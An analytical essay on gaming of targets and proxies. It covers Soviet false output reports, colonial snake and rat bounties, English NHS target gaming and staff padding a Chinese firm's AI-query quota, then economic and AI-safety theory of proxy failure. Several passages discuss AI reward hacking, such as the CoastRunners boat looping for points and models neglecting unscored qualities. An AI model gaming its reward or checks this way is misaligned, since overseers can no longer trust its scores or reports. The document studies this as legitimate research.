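Gregory and Harrison write in *Allocation under Dictatorship* that scholars had almost no direct evidence of how the centre exercised power before the Soviet archives opened. They relied mainly on emigrants and the censored press for evidence of false reporting. Emigrants said that small deceptions were common and large ones rare and dangerous. The archives confirm that large ones happened. Where Harrison could measure a fraud against the plan, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations.

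Very few cases of false reporting are known. In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree calling for a "resolute struggle" against it, and 160 trials followed between October and June 1947. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months, usually sent them to prison, and sentenced four to death. By comparison, a campaign against theft of state property led to more than 300,000 long prison sentences in 1948 alone.

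In normal times the Communist Party investigated its own members, who included most managers. Its central control commission left files on only 101 cases of false reporting from 1943 to 1962, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. It considered 88 of them proven. Four out of five ended in reassignment or something milder, such as a reprimand, and investigators considered prosecution in about one in seven. Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud.

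Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these files, because nobody knows how many frauds took place and local officials probably settled most cases themselves. Harrison offers an illustration in which about one minor fraud in a thousand is recorded, but that figure depends on assumptions about the ratio of small frauds to large ones, drawn partly from surveys of misconduct among scientists.

The economist Alec Nove argued in 1956 that there was no reason to expect more cheating in one year than another. If so, false reports would exaggerate the level of Soviet output but not its growth, just as a clock that is always ten minutes fast still measures an hour correctly. But Harrison found three waves of fraud, the last and largest of which peaked in 1960. The waves probably reflected more cheating and not just closer inspection, because the average fraud was larger in years with more cases,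 whereas closer inspection would have turned up more petty ones.

### What the authorities gained by tolerating it

The authorities gained by being lenient with managers who broke rules. Experienced managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned from the purges of the 1930s how damaging it was to destroy them. Superiors could also keep evidence of an offence and use it later to control the offender. Almost every manager had to break some rule to meet the plan, so it was hard to tell whether an offender was disloyal or zealous.

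Many superiors needed the false figures as much as the managers did. A provincial party secretary set demands for the farms below and faced demands from Moscow, and so was both a principal and an agent. Suppliers' superiors in the local party, local government or a ministry made up about a fifth of the people accused in party investigations, but only about 6% of defendants in the trials for which Harrison has summaries.

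False reports also let the leadership avoid admitting that a plan was impossible. In late 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising annual deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, made extravagant promises, and other regions followed. Farms slaughtered their breeding stock, and officials counted some deliveries twice and others before they were made. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that actually meeting the targets would have been worse for consumers in the long run, because farms would have had to slaughter even more animals.

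This defence of lying takes the impossible plan as given. Tolerating false reports helped officials survive a bad target, but it also weakened the evidence that the target was bad. With accurate reports, the leadership could have seen the damage earlier and changed the plan.

### Foresight and the next target

The potato scheme required strategic understanding, judged by the same observations used earlier for the schools. Months before any delivery was due, the officials in Ovruch agreed what the farms would pay for failing to deliver. They may have copied the idea from another district, but someone had to work out how to combine a receipt, a storage agreement and two prices. They also hid the scheme from Moscow but told everyone whose help they needed about it. Factories that made heavy products to meet a target in tonnes had much less to hide, and could have picked up the habit by repeating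 whatever had earned a bonus.

The aftermath of the 1946 decree doesn't clearly show whether managers responded to beliefs about being caught. In June 1947 Russia's justice minister wrote that new cases had become rare and that none involved an offence committed after the decree. Managers may have heard about the campaign and stopped, but prosecutors may also have lost interest. There were real trials as well as rumours of them, and party investigators found another wave of fraud between 1947 and 1952. The later spread of fraud doesn't prove that each manager had worked out the risks either. Harrison suggests that managers copied one another, so a scheme could have spread among people who knew only that it seemed to work.

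Holding back output to protect next year's target differs from maximizing a score with fixed rules, because the agent has to give up a reward now for a later one. The boat in CoastRunners could circle forever without the game reducing the value of its targets, but a Soviet manager who produced 110 changed the rule for the following year. A learner that judges each choice only by its immediate bonus would keep choosing 110 when it could, because the bonus is 40 rather than 32.

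Holding back output to avoid higher targets does not always require an understanding of planners. A manager with monthly plans might learn after a few painful months that large successes led to trouble. Ministries that reassigned directors who failed would also have kept the cautious ones, whatever their reasons for caution. A reinforcement-learning program can learn the same restraint if its training credits actions with later rewards and it goes through the cycle of high output and rising targets many times. It could not show this restraint before first experiencing a rising target, unless something in its earlier training had prepared it.

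People's behaviour can closely follow the rule that sets their future targets, as a modern experiment shows. Brahm and Poblete (2018), in *Incentives and ratcheting in a multiproduct firm*, varied the monthly goals of 53 salespeople at a Chilean drinks company. When goals did not ratchet, the salespeople sold more of a product category if the return to effort on it rose. When they had reason to think strategically about future goals, they did the opposite. The immediate reward alone cannot explain this reversal, though people used to goals based on past sales could have learned it from experience.

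The size of the effect is less certain. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Poblete and Brahm, 2026) describes the earlier evidence on lost output as mixed, but reports that sales rose when a Chilean drinks company reduced ratcheting. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, warns that the tests in earlier research could detect an effect where none existed.

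In the 16 cases of false reporting from the Soviet archives for which Harrison had the figure, the lowest claim was exactly 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Overfulfilment earned generous rewards, and inventing more output took no extra labour or materials, so a manager interested only in this month's bonus might have claimed 110 or 120%. Harrison takes the small claims as a sign that managers were protecting themselves from higher targets, although a small lie is also easier to hide than a large one.

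## How well documented are the bounty, hospital and workplace cases?

The Soviet nail story does not include a factory's name, and the most famous bounty story has a similar weakness. In it, British officials in colonial Delhi offered money for dead cobras, local people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the officials cancelled the bounty. A rat bounty in Hanoi is much better documented. The best evidence comes from the English health service and from a Chinese company's rules on staff use of AI, because outsiders could check the numbers in both cases.

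### Cobras in Delhi

The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book of that name. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, finds little evidence for the bounty story behind it, and The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal. Accounts also differ on what was paid for. The Week says cobra skins, while Lucas and Fuller (2018), in *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship*, say tails.

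The rumour of breeding is much older than Siebert's book. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to Madras, in southern India, where in 1872 the government began paying two annas for every venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. In May 1873, after the bounty had cost £15,728 in a year, the government halved it and limited it to cobras. That September the *Morning Advertiser* mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. It added that breeding seemed unnecessary, since Madras had so much wild land that the supply of snakes seemed unlimited.

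Officials soon took the idea seriously. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued that higher rewards for snakes would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought breeding in captivity "highly improbable" and knew of no cobras that had bred in confinement. He suggested that the rumour came from people who found snake eggs, hatched them and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office, added that venomous snakes grew too slowly for breeding to be profitable.

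The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. As a snake-rescue group, it has an interest in discrediting the story, but it gives dates and file numbers that others can check. Its evidence does not rule out small-scale gaming. Fayrer assumed that a breeder would have to raise snakes to full size, but Phipson described people claiming rewards for newly hatched ones. Still, none of the nineteenth-century documents it quotes mentions breeders in Delhi or breeders releasing their snakes.

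The cobra story is therefore too weak to support even the outcome claim, that gaming occurs in different substrates. Nobody has identified any breeders, so we can't check for the three observations used earlier (gaming before any feedback, concealment, and a response to beliefs about being checked). The clearest strategic understanding in the record is that of the principal, Bombay's officials, who foresaw a way to game their bounty and used it as a reason to keep the reward low. If low rewards made breeding unprofitable, the lack of known breeders doesn't show what people would have done for more money.

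### Rats in Hanoi

John and colleagues open their paper on proxy failure with the Hanoi rat bounty of 1902, which the historian Michael Vann reconstructed from colonial archives. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini interviews Vann about the discovery. In 1995 Vann opened a file in Aix-en-Provence and found about a hundred forms listing the rats killed each day in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The daily count began at a few hundred, rose above 20,000 and then fell to zero, and nothing in the file explained the figures.

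Vann pieced the rest together from other archives, memoirs and medical records. The French feared that plague would arrive from southern China, and rats were thriving in the new sewers under the French part of the city. The goal was to prevent an epidemic, and the proxy was at first the number of dead rats people handed in. According to *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid about a penny for each.

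The change made rats easier to count, but it also made the bounty easier to game, because a tail, unlike a corpse, does not prove that a rat has died. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails just outside the city. They then found farms in nearby villages where people were breeding rats for the bounty, and a smuggling network that brought rats to Hanoi from elsewhere in northern Vietnam.

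Accounts of the Hanoi rat bounty differ on the order of events. Franceschini dates the bounty to April, after the city had failed to get its workers to hunt rats in the sewers. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, the city first hired Vietnamese rat catchers, whose daily total peaked at 20,114 on 12 June, and only later offered everyone a cent per tail. If Saigoneer is right, that peak, the most striking figure in the case, counts rats killed by hired catchers and has little to do with gaming.

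Neither interview includes an estimate of how many tails came from farmed rats. The surviving records are mainly French, and Saigoneer notes that the Vietnamese point of view is harder to find. French officials may have exaggerated the cunning of the people they ruled, but they had little reason to invent a story that humiliated them. There is therefore good evidence that people bred rats, but little evidence of how many did so or why.

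The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols disputes the lesson that John and colleagues draw from Hanoi. In his view, the tally was part of a set of exploitative practices meant to build a new France in Asia, not simply a faulty proxy, and the goal was impossible because French sewers in a tropical climate were an ideal home for rats. He thinks people gamed the bounty to keep everyone happy under rules that nobody could satisfy, rather than out of amoral self-interest. He supports this with an experiment in which participants could lie about a coin toss to earn money. They lied when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure fair.

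The choice of proxy mattered in the rat bounty even if the colonial regime was unjust and the goal was out of reach. If the government had kept paying for corpses instead of tails, nobody would have had a reason to cut off a rat's tail and let the rat go. Fernández-Dols's objection therefore doesn't explain the tailless rats. He may still be right that people game more when they consider the principal illegitimate. That would be a difference between people and the program steering the boat in CoastRunners, which could not judge whether OpenAI was fair.

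Rat farming required planning, since a farmer had to feed the animals before there were any tails to sell. Cutting off a rat's tail and releasing it required less planning, and the practice could have spread by imitation once somebody noticed that the office never asked for the body. The farmers worked outside the city, but the tailless rats exposed the scheme, so any concealment was poor. Vann's interviews don't show whether people changed their behaviour when they expected an inspection.

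### Ambulances and waiting times in England

From 2001 the English Department of Health gave each National Health Service organisation, known as a trust, a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of trusts with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare this system to Soviet planning and ask how much of the improvement it produced was real.

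The reported improvement was large. From 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some trusts reached only 40% in 1999–2000, but even the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03, when the target began to count heavily towards the star rating. In hospital emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments.

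The gaming of the ambulance target was visible in the recorded response times. If nobody alters the records, the number of responses should fall unevenly as times get longer, with slightly fewer at nine minutes than at eight. Bevan and Hood call this a "noisy decline". Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, which suggests that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. The health inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times in this way.

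Trusts could also influence which calls counted and when timing began. The share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people in time. Moving depots requires no false records, but it leaves rural patients waiting longer.

Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds to meet a target for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

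Other evidence suggests that some of the improvement was real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Trusts supplied the English figures themselves, so some of this difference could be false reporting. But when auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found errors of some kind at 19 and deliberate misreporting at only three. Unless the auditors missed a great deal, false reporting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

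Patient surveys provide an audit measure for the four-hour target, because patients had nothing to gain from a hospital's rating. In 2002–03, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, compared with 77% in 2004–05. This suggests an improvement, but a smaller one than hospitals claimed. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%, and faulty memories would have to be very common to explain the 19-point gap.

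Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. This is strong evidence that gaming occurred and harmed some patients, but weak evidence that the targets did more harm than good.

Altering a response time is a form of concealment and makes sense only to someone who knows the threshold. According to the British Medical Association, hospitals also planned around the audit, commonly drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations for the period when their waiting times would count. Staff who prepare for a known measurement period act on a belief about when someone will check them. But the checking really did change, so a hospital could have learned the habit from earlier rounds. Gaming was not universal, and some trusts reported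 their own failings without being asked.

### A quota for AI queries

The most detailed evidence concerns a medical-device company in China that wanted its staff to use an AI assistant. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) had the text and time of every query. The company opened the assistant to its office, sales and research staff on 1 March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. On 31 March it ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it.

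By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once. The quota applied to everyone from the same day, so Gong and colleagues have no comparison group to show how many would have started without it.

About 31% of queries either repeated one that the same employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with the job. Gong and colleagues used a language model to judge whether queries were work-related, and its labels agreed closely with those of three people on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Staff sent about 3% of a month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7 to 8% on each of the last few days.

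The true share of padding may have been higher than 31%. Only exact copies counted as repeats, so an employee who changed a word, or made up a plausible work question and ignored the answer, would have added to the useful total. The share could also have been lower, because some people may have repeated a question after getting a poor answer.

In July the company halved the target to 100, after employees complained that 200 queries took too much time. Head office announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. As a result, 19 branches switched at once, eight switched later and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This confusion allowed Gong and colleagues to compare employees under different targets in the same month. They estimated

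$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\, L_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt},$$

where $Y_{ijt}$ is the number of queries that employee $i$ in branch $j$ sent in month $t$, and $L_{jt}$ is 1 if the branch had adopted the lower target and 0 if it had not. The term $\alpha_i$ removes lasting differences between employees, $\lambda_t$ removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever remains. That leaves $\beta$ as the effect of the lower target, provided that the branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. Before the switch they did, and neither their size nor their earlier AI use predicted when they switched.

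| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of halving the target |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.69 (about 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.72 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | about +7% |

Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall in queries, and their share of the total dropped from 31% to 18%. The spike moved from 200 to 100. Employees who had never been close to 200 sent about as many queries as before, but more of them were useful. Even people who had tried the assistant before the quota existed padded their counts less, so the higher target had led willing users to game it too.

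The sales result is less certain. It comes from more than 500 employees in eight branches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 14%. The effect is also surprisingly large, since 30 queries at two minutes each take only an hour a month. Gong and colleagues suggest that sales staff may also have used the assistant for better purposes or lost less selling time to the end-of-month rush, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

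This case is this section's best evidence for the conditions claim, because gaming became rarer when the pressure fell while the assistant and the method of counting queries stayed the same. Press accounts of "tokenmaxxing", the technology industry's name for inflating one's AI use, are much weaker evidence. Amazon, for instance, withdrew a leaderboard of its employees' AI use, but Gong and colleagues point out that press accounts cannot show how common such gaming is.

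Employees' response to the new target also shows that they acted on a rule they had been told about. The assistant displayed a running count but not the target, so employees had to learn the target from their branch, and padding fell as soon as a branch announced the change. Someone who learned only from warnings and fines would have had to send fewer than 200 queries and see what happened. This is not a pure test of belief, because the branches' enforcement changed along with employees' beliefs. There is little sign of concealment, although Gong and colleagues' method would have missed an employee who disguised the padding well.

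### Reading a spike

Both the ambulance times and the query counts bunched at a threshold. This is good evidence that the threshold affected what people did or recorded, because people working normally would have no reason to stop at exactly 200 queries. It is much weaker evidence of what they intended.

Suppose an employee has a real use for 50 queries a month, would pay 1 yuan to avoid each extra one, and is fined 200 yuan for missing a target of 200 queries. Sending 150 useless queries is as bad as losing 150 yuan, which is less than the fine, so the employee does best by sending exactly 200. If the target falls to 100, the employee does best by sending 100, of which 50 are useless. A person who worked this out would stop at the target, and so would a simple learning program that tried different totals and kept the one with the lowest cost, even if it had no information about why the company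 wanted anyone to use AI.

A spike can also reflect useful work. A hospital that treats a patient after three hours and 55 minutes may have hurried to meet the target, but the patient still gets treated sooner. Emergency departments did show a peak at four hours, though it was much less pronounced than the one in the ambulance data. An investigator needs evidence beyond the distribution, such as patient surveys or the text of the queries, to tell faster care from false records. A smooth distribution doesn't prove honesty either, because a careful cheat can avoid the exact threshold. The falsified Soviet reports typically claimed slightly more than the plan required.

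### Why the neat failures survive

Vann published an article on the rat hunt in 2003 and expected a few dozen colleagues to read it. In 2012 the producers of *Freakonomics* called him because the story illustrated "perverse incentives", a term he had never heard. Economists and business journalists then began to cite it. The article was based on good archival work, but they found it because it fitted a lesson they already taught. The cobra story fitted the same lesson and spread without any archival work to support it.

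Retelling can also make careful findings more dramatic. Bevan and Hood found gaming by a significant minority of organisations, alongside improvements that may have been partly real. The University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited* said they had found that managing by targets "always creates gaming".

Even if every story were true, a collection of them would exaggerate how often targets fail. Suppose that 10 targets in 100 fail badly, and that people retell each failure 20 times as often as each success. There will then be 200 stories about failures for every 90 about successes, and a reader who judges by the stories will conclude that more than two-thirds of targets fail, when the true figure is one in ten. The fall in English waiting times is less entertaining than the rat farms, and some successes may never be written about.

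Jacob and Levitt's study of Chicago classrooms avoids much of this bias because it counted honest classrooms as well as suspicious ones. Gong and colleagues also counted both employees who used the assistant for work and those who padded their totals. But they studied only one company, and researchers may be more likely to write about a quota that went wrong. The study's figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when a company relaxes a demanding quota than of how often such quotas lead to gaming.

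## What structure do human and machine gaming have in common?

Well-documented cases show that gaming happens, but they don't show whether they have anything in common beyond how people describe them. Researchers in several fields have therefore tried to work out in general when improving a rewarded measure stops serving the measure's purpose.

### Why principals use proxies

A principal could avoid proxy failure by rewarding the goal itself, but John and colleagues argue that this is very often impossible, partly because many goals are hard to observe. Officials in Hanoi could not keep a running count of living rats, and even an accurate count would not have shown whose work had reduced the number. Nobody can foresee every way of raising a measure, so a proxy that works for familiar actions may fail for new ones. A principal also has to choose between options, and an official who ranks a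 hundred schools consistently is in effect giving each school a single number.

The need to choose explains why there is a single number. That number could in principle be the right one, but it goes wrong because principals cannot observe or foresee everything that matters.

The boat race is a partial exception, because a program can easily record when a boat crosses the finish line. OpenAI's researchers used the game's points because they were already available and seemed close enough to the goal. A principal who chose a proxy for convenience can replace it more easily when it fails than Hanoi's officials could replace theirs.

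### Two conditions and three kinds of action

According to John and colleagues, pressure towards proxy failure arises when two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for agents, through rewards, penalties or selection. There must also be ways of raising the proxy that at least partly bypass the goal. Their causal diagram separates an agent's possible actions by what they affect:

| What the action serves | Example in Hanoi | Example in a school |
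|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | Keeping rats out of the sewers | Teaching useful material that the test leaves out |
| Both the goal and the proxy | Killing a local rat and handing in its tail | Teaching the tested subject well |
| Only the proxy | Smuggling in rats from elsewhere | Altering pupils' answers |

The principal rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both the proxy and the goal. But actions that serve only the proxy earn the same reward, and agents may spend time on these instead of on actions that serve only the goal. Some actions that serve the proxy also harm the goal directly. John and colleagues note that a diagram of the Hanoi case would need an extra arrow to show this, because breeding rats worsened the infestation.

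Actions that serve only the proxy often seem to take fewer resources than actions that serve the goal, which is why agents drift towards them, even without looking for them deliberately. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to reach one. John and colleagues treat speed in this race as a proxy for health. A weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival, and over generations selection has favoured exceptionally strong forearms.

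The cases give both conditions some support. Padding at the Chinese medical-device company fell when it halved its quota for AI queries, so weaker pressure did reduce gaming. Hanoi's switch from paying for whole rats to paying for tails created a new way to collect the bounty without serving its goal, although no city ran the two bounties side by side. John and colleagues also propose that the more causally complex a system is, the less likely the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. They give reasons for this but acknowledge that it still needs rigorous testing.

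### What can stop the failure

The two conditions create a pressure that other forces can resist. Suppose a sales department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make. Staff can cut calls short to make more of them, and so sell less. If profits fall, managers have a reason to change the measure, and a firm that never changes it may go bankrupt. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be worse in planned economies, which lack this check. But the market protects only the firm's goal of making a profit, so it doesn't stop a factory from raising its profits by polluting a river.

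Some proxies are hard to raise without serving the goal. Biologists call a trait an "index signal" when it is so closely tied to an animal's quality that the animal cannot fake it. A spelling test drawn at random from a long list of words is almost as hard to fake. Other proxies remain informative even when agents inflate them. If every teacher adds five points to every mark, the marks still rank the pupils correctly.

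A principal can also reduce the pressure by rewarding the proxy less. According to John and colleagues, economists have repeatedly found that the more easily agents can distort a measure, the weaker the best incentive is. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

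These constraints help explain why the same accountability rules improved some Texas high schools in the 1990s and led to gaming in others. They also make the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute any proxy's failure to pressure and its survival to a strong enough constraint. A fair test would have to measure the constraints before anyone knew the outcome. John and colleagues concede that they do not know what a formal model of their unified mechanism would look like.

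### Whose goal counts?

The journal published the theory with 20 commentaries by 35 authors, several of whom asked who decides what the goal is. John and colleagues had described the peacock's tail as a proxy that peahens use to judge a male's quality. By their account, Nonacs replied that a peahen's true goal is to have successful offspring. If other peahens prefer large tails, a son with a large tail is a success, so nothing has failed. John and colleagues accept this view as valid but think the distinction between proxy and goal still matters. They argue that peafowl on a neighbouring island who had never started competing over tails would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average.

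Pernu raised a similar point about addiction. Many addictive drugs act on dopamine, which the brain uses as a proxy for how valuable an action is. The result is bad for the person but, in Pernu's words, "from the perspective of the dopamine system there's a success". Pernu thought a fully general theory should avoid speaking of goals and agents. Bartlett, by contrast, objected that the theory puts too much weight on selection and too little on goal-directed behaviour in evolution.

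John and colleagues answer that there is no single correct goal. Whether a proxy has failed always depends on which principal, goal and agent the observer has chosen. This answer works better for institutions and trained machines than for peafowl, because in those cases somebody set the measure and can often say why. For example, OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, regardless of what the program was rewarded for.

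Even in institutions, different principals can want different things. The false meat deliveries from Ryazan served the province's leaders until the scandal broke, but deprived Moscow of accurate figures. An observer who chooses the goal after seeing the result can call almost anything a failure, so a useful test has to specify the goal in advance.

John and colleagues wondered whether their theory overgeneralized, and whether "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing". Economists, biologists and AI researchers had each built up a literature on the problem without combining them, perhaps for good reason. John and colleagues came to think that barriers between disciplines better explained why the literatures were separate. It took them more than three years of almost weekly meetings to become confident that they were all talking about the same thing.

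They were also encouraged by the many new examples in the commentaries. But their article had asked for examples, and more of them cannot settle the doubt, because a loose enough description will fit any number of cases. A model that predicts how much gaming harms the goal, and when it does no harm, would be better evidence.

### Two tasks and one score

Economists have had such a model since 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If an employer rewards what it can measure, workers shift effort to the measured tasks and neglect the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI systems. The designer corresponds to the employer, the AI system to the worker, and the tasks to different qualities of the system's work, such as accuracy and clarity.

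In the model, the agent divides a limited amount of effort among these qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on the principal's real objective, which the agent has absorbed to some degree. The share that depends on the score is $\lambda$ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1.

Take two tasks that matter equally to the principal, and suppose that output on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has 10 units of effort, and only task 1 counts towards the score, with a reward weight of 1. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the efforts on the two tasks, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing

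$$\lambda\sqrt{e_1} + (1-\lambda)\left(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\right) = \sqrt{e_1} + (1-\lambda)\sqrt{e_2}, \qquad e_1+e_2=10.$$

Because of the square roots, each further unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. The agent therefore does best when a little extra effort on either task would be worth the same to it, which happens when $e_2/e_1=(1-\lambda)^2$.

| Share of motivation from the score ($\lambda$) | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Score | Value to the principal |
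|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As the score becomes more important to the agent, the score rises and the value falls. When half of the agent's motivation comes from the score, the principal loses only about 5% of the value, although effort on task 2 has fallen by more than half. When nine tenths of it does, the loss is 23%. The model therefore fits institutions in which gaming is common but overall results are still tolerable.

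The model also assumes that the agent always uses all 10 units of effort, so a score can only do harm. In practice, a principal may introduce a score because people are not trying hard enough. If the agent would otherwise put 2 units into each task, the value without a score is 2.83. If a score gets the agent to use all 10 units, split 8 to 2, the value rises to 4.24. This may have happened in the English ambulance services, which became faster while also gaming their target.

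Wang and Huang generalize this result. They prove that whenever an evaluation leaves out some qualities and the agent responds to it at all, the outcome is worse for the principal than the best possible one. They conclude that reward hacking will persist under any finite evaluation, whatever the training method.

That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that an evaluation with fewer outputs than qualities must leave some qualities out. If the principal in the example scored the sum of both outputs, the evaluation would still produce a single number, and the agent would split its effort equally. The proof covers evaluations that ignore some qualities completely, so it does not rule out a single score that gives every quality the right weight, although the limits on observation make such a score hard to build.

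The same problem affects their argument that gaming will get worse as AI systems use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, and each pair may interact in a way that needs checking. If the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of interactions it covers will shrink towards zero. A growing organization has a similar problem with departments that have to work together. But one important interaction may matter more than a thousand unchecked ones, so the unchecked share does not show how much value is at risk.

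A principal can usually see a machine's incentives more clearly than a person's. A designer can often calculate how strongly an AI system's reward responds to each quality, and so predict before deployment which qualities the system will neglect. Wang and Huang point out that employers can rarely do this with people. But the designer still has to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

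### Maximizing the proxy completely

An agent with $\lambda = 1$ cares only about the score and abandons task 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that this happens under much more general conditions. They described the world as a list of features, such as a school's maths results and its music teaching. The proxy depends on only some of the features, every feature uses limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. When an optimizer maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest level.

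If a school can raise its maths score even slightly by moving time from music to maths, it has not reached the highest possible score while it still teaches an hour of music a week. The same proof applies to any omitted feature above its minimum.

This theorem is more specific about where an optimizer ends up than the earlier theorem on reward gaming, which showed only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the goal. But it still does not show that the result is worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition under which optimizing the proxy does arbitrarily large harm to the goal, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

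Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that real features may have a floor that prevents most of the damage. The added condition also excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail when there is such a limit. Neth illustrates the first objection with two features, $x$ and $y$, which could stand for happiness and beauty. Their true value is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the possible states are those with

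$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0,\; y \ge 0.$$

The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy pushes $y$ to 0 and $x$ to about 4.25, so the total is also 4.25. Whether that is an improvement depends on the starting point:

| Starting state | Value at the start | Value after maximizing the proxy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=3,\ y=3$ | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
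| $x=2,\ y=2$ | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

The route also matters. Suppose an optimizer starts from (2, 2) and raises $x$ without changing $y$ until it runs out of resources at (4, 2), where the total is 6. From there, raising $x$ by the last quarter of a unit lowers $y$ by 2 units. A principal who stopped at (4, 2) would have gained far more than one who insisted on the highest possible score.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Schools fit the same pattern, since one that already teaches a broad curriculum well has more to lose from a narrow test than one that teaches almost nothing.

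These results describe the end point of optimization but don't show when it will be reached. Few institutions push a score near its maximum. Neth suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy, but admits that the fall is often hard to notice. Texas had a warning of this kind in its results on the national test.

### Why rare, large errors matter

A proxy can also fail when nobody redirects any effort and a principal simply selects whatever scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error:

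$$M = G + \xi.$$

A measure $M$ tracks a goal $G$ with some error $\xi$ (xi). When a principal keeps only the options with the highest $M$, the effect on $G$ depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose a city has 1,000 teachers, half of them good and half bad. Good teachers score about 1 and bad ones about 0, but a clerical error gives ten teachers, five good and five bad, an extra 10 points. If the city promotes the 500 with the highest scores, 495 of them will be good. If it is more selective and promotes only the top ten, it will pick the ten teachers whose scores were wrong, and only five of them will be good, which is no better than choosing at random.

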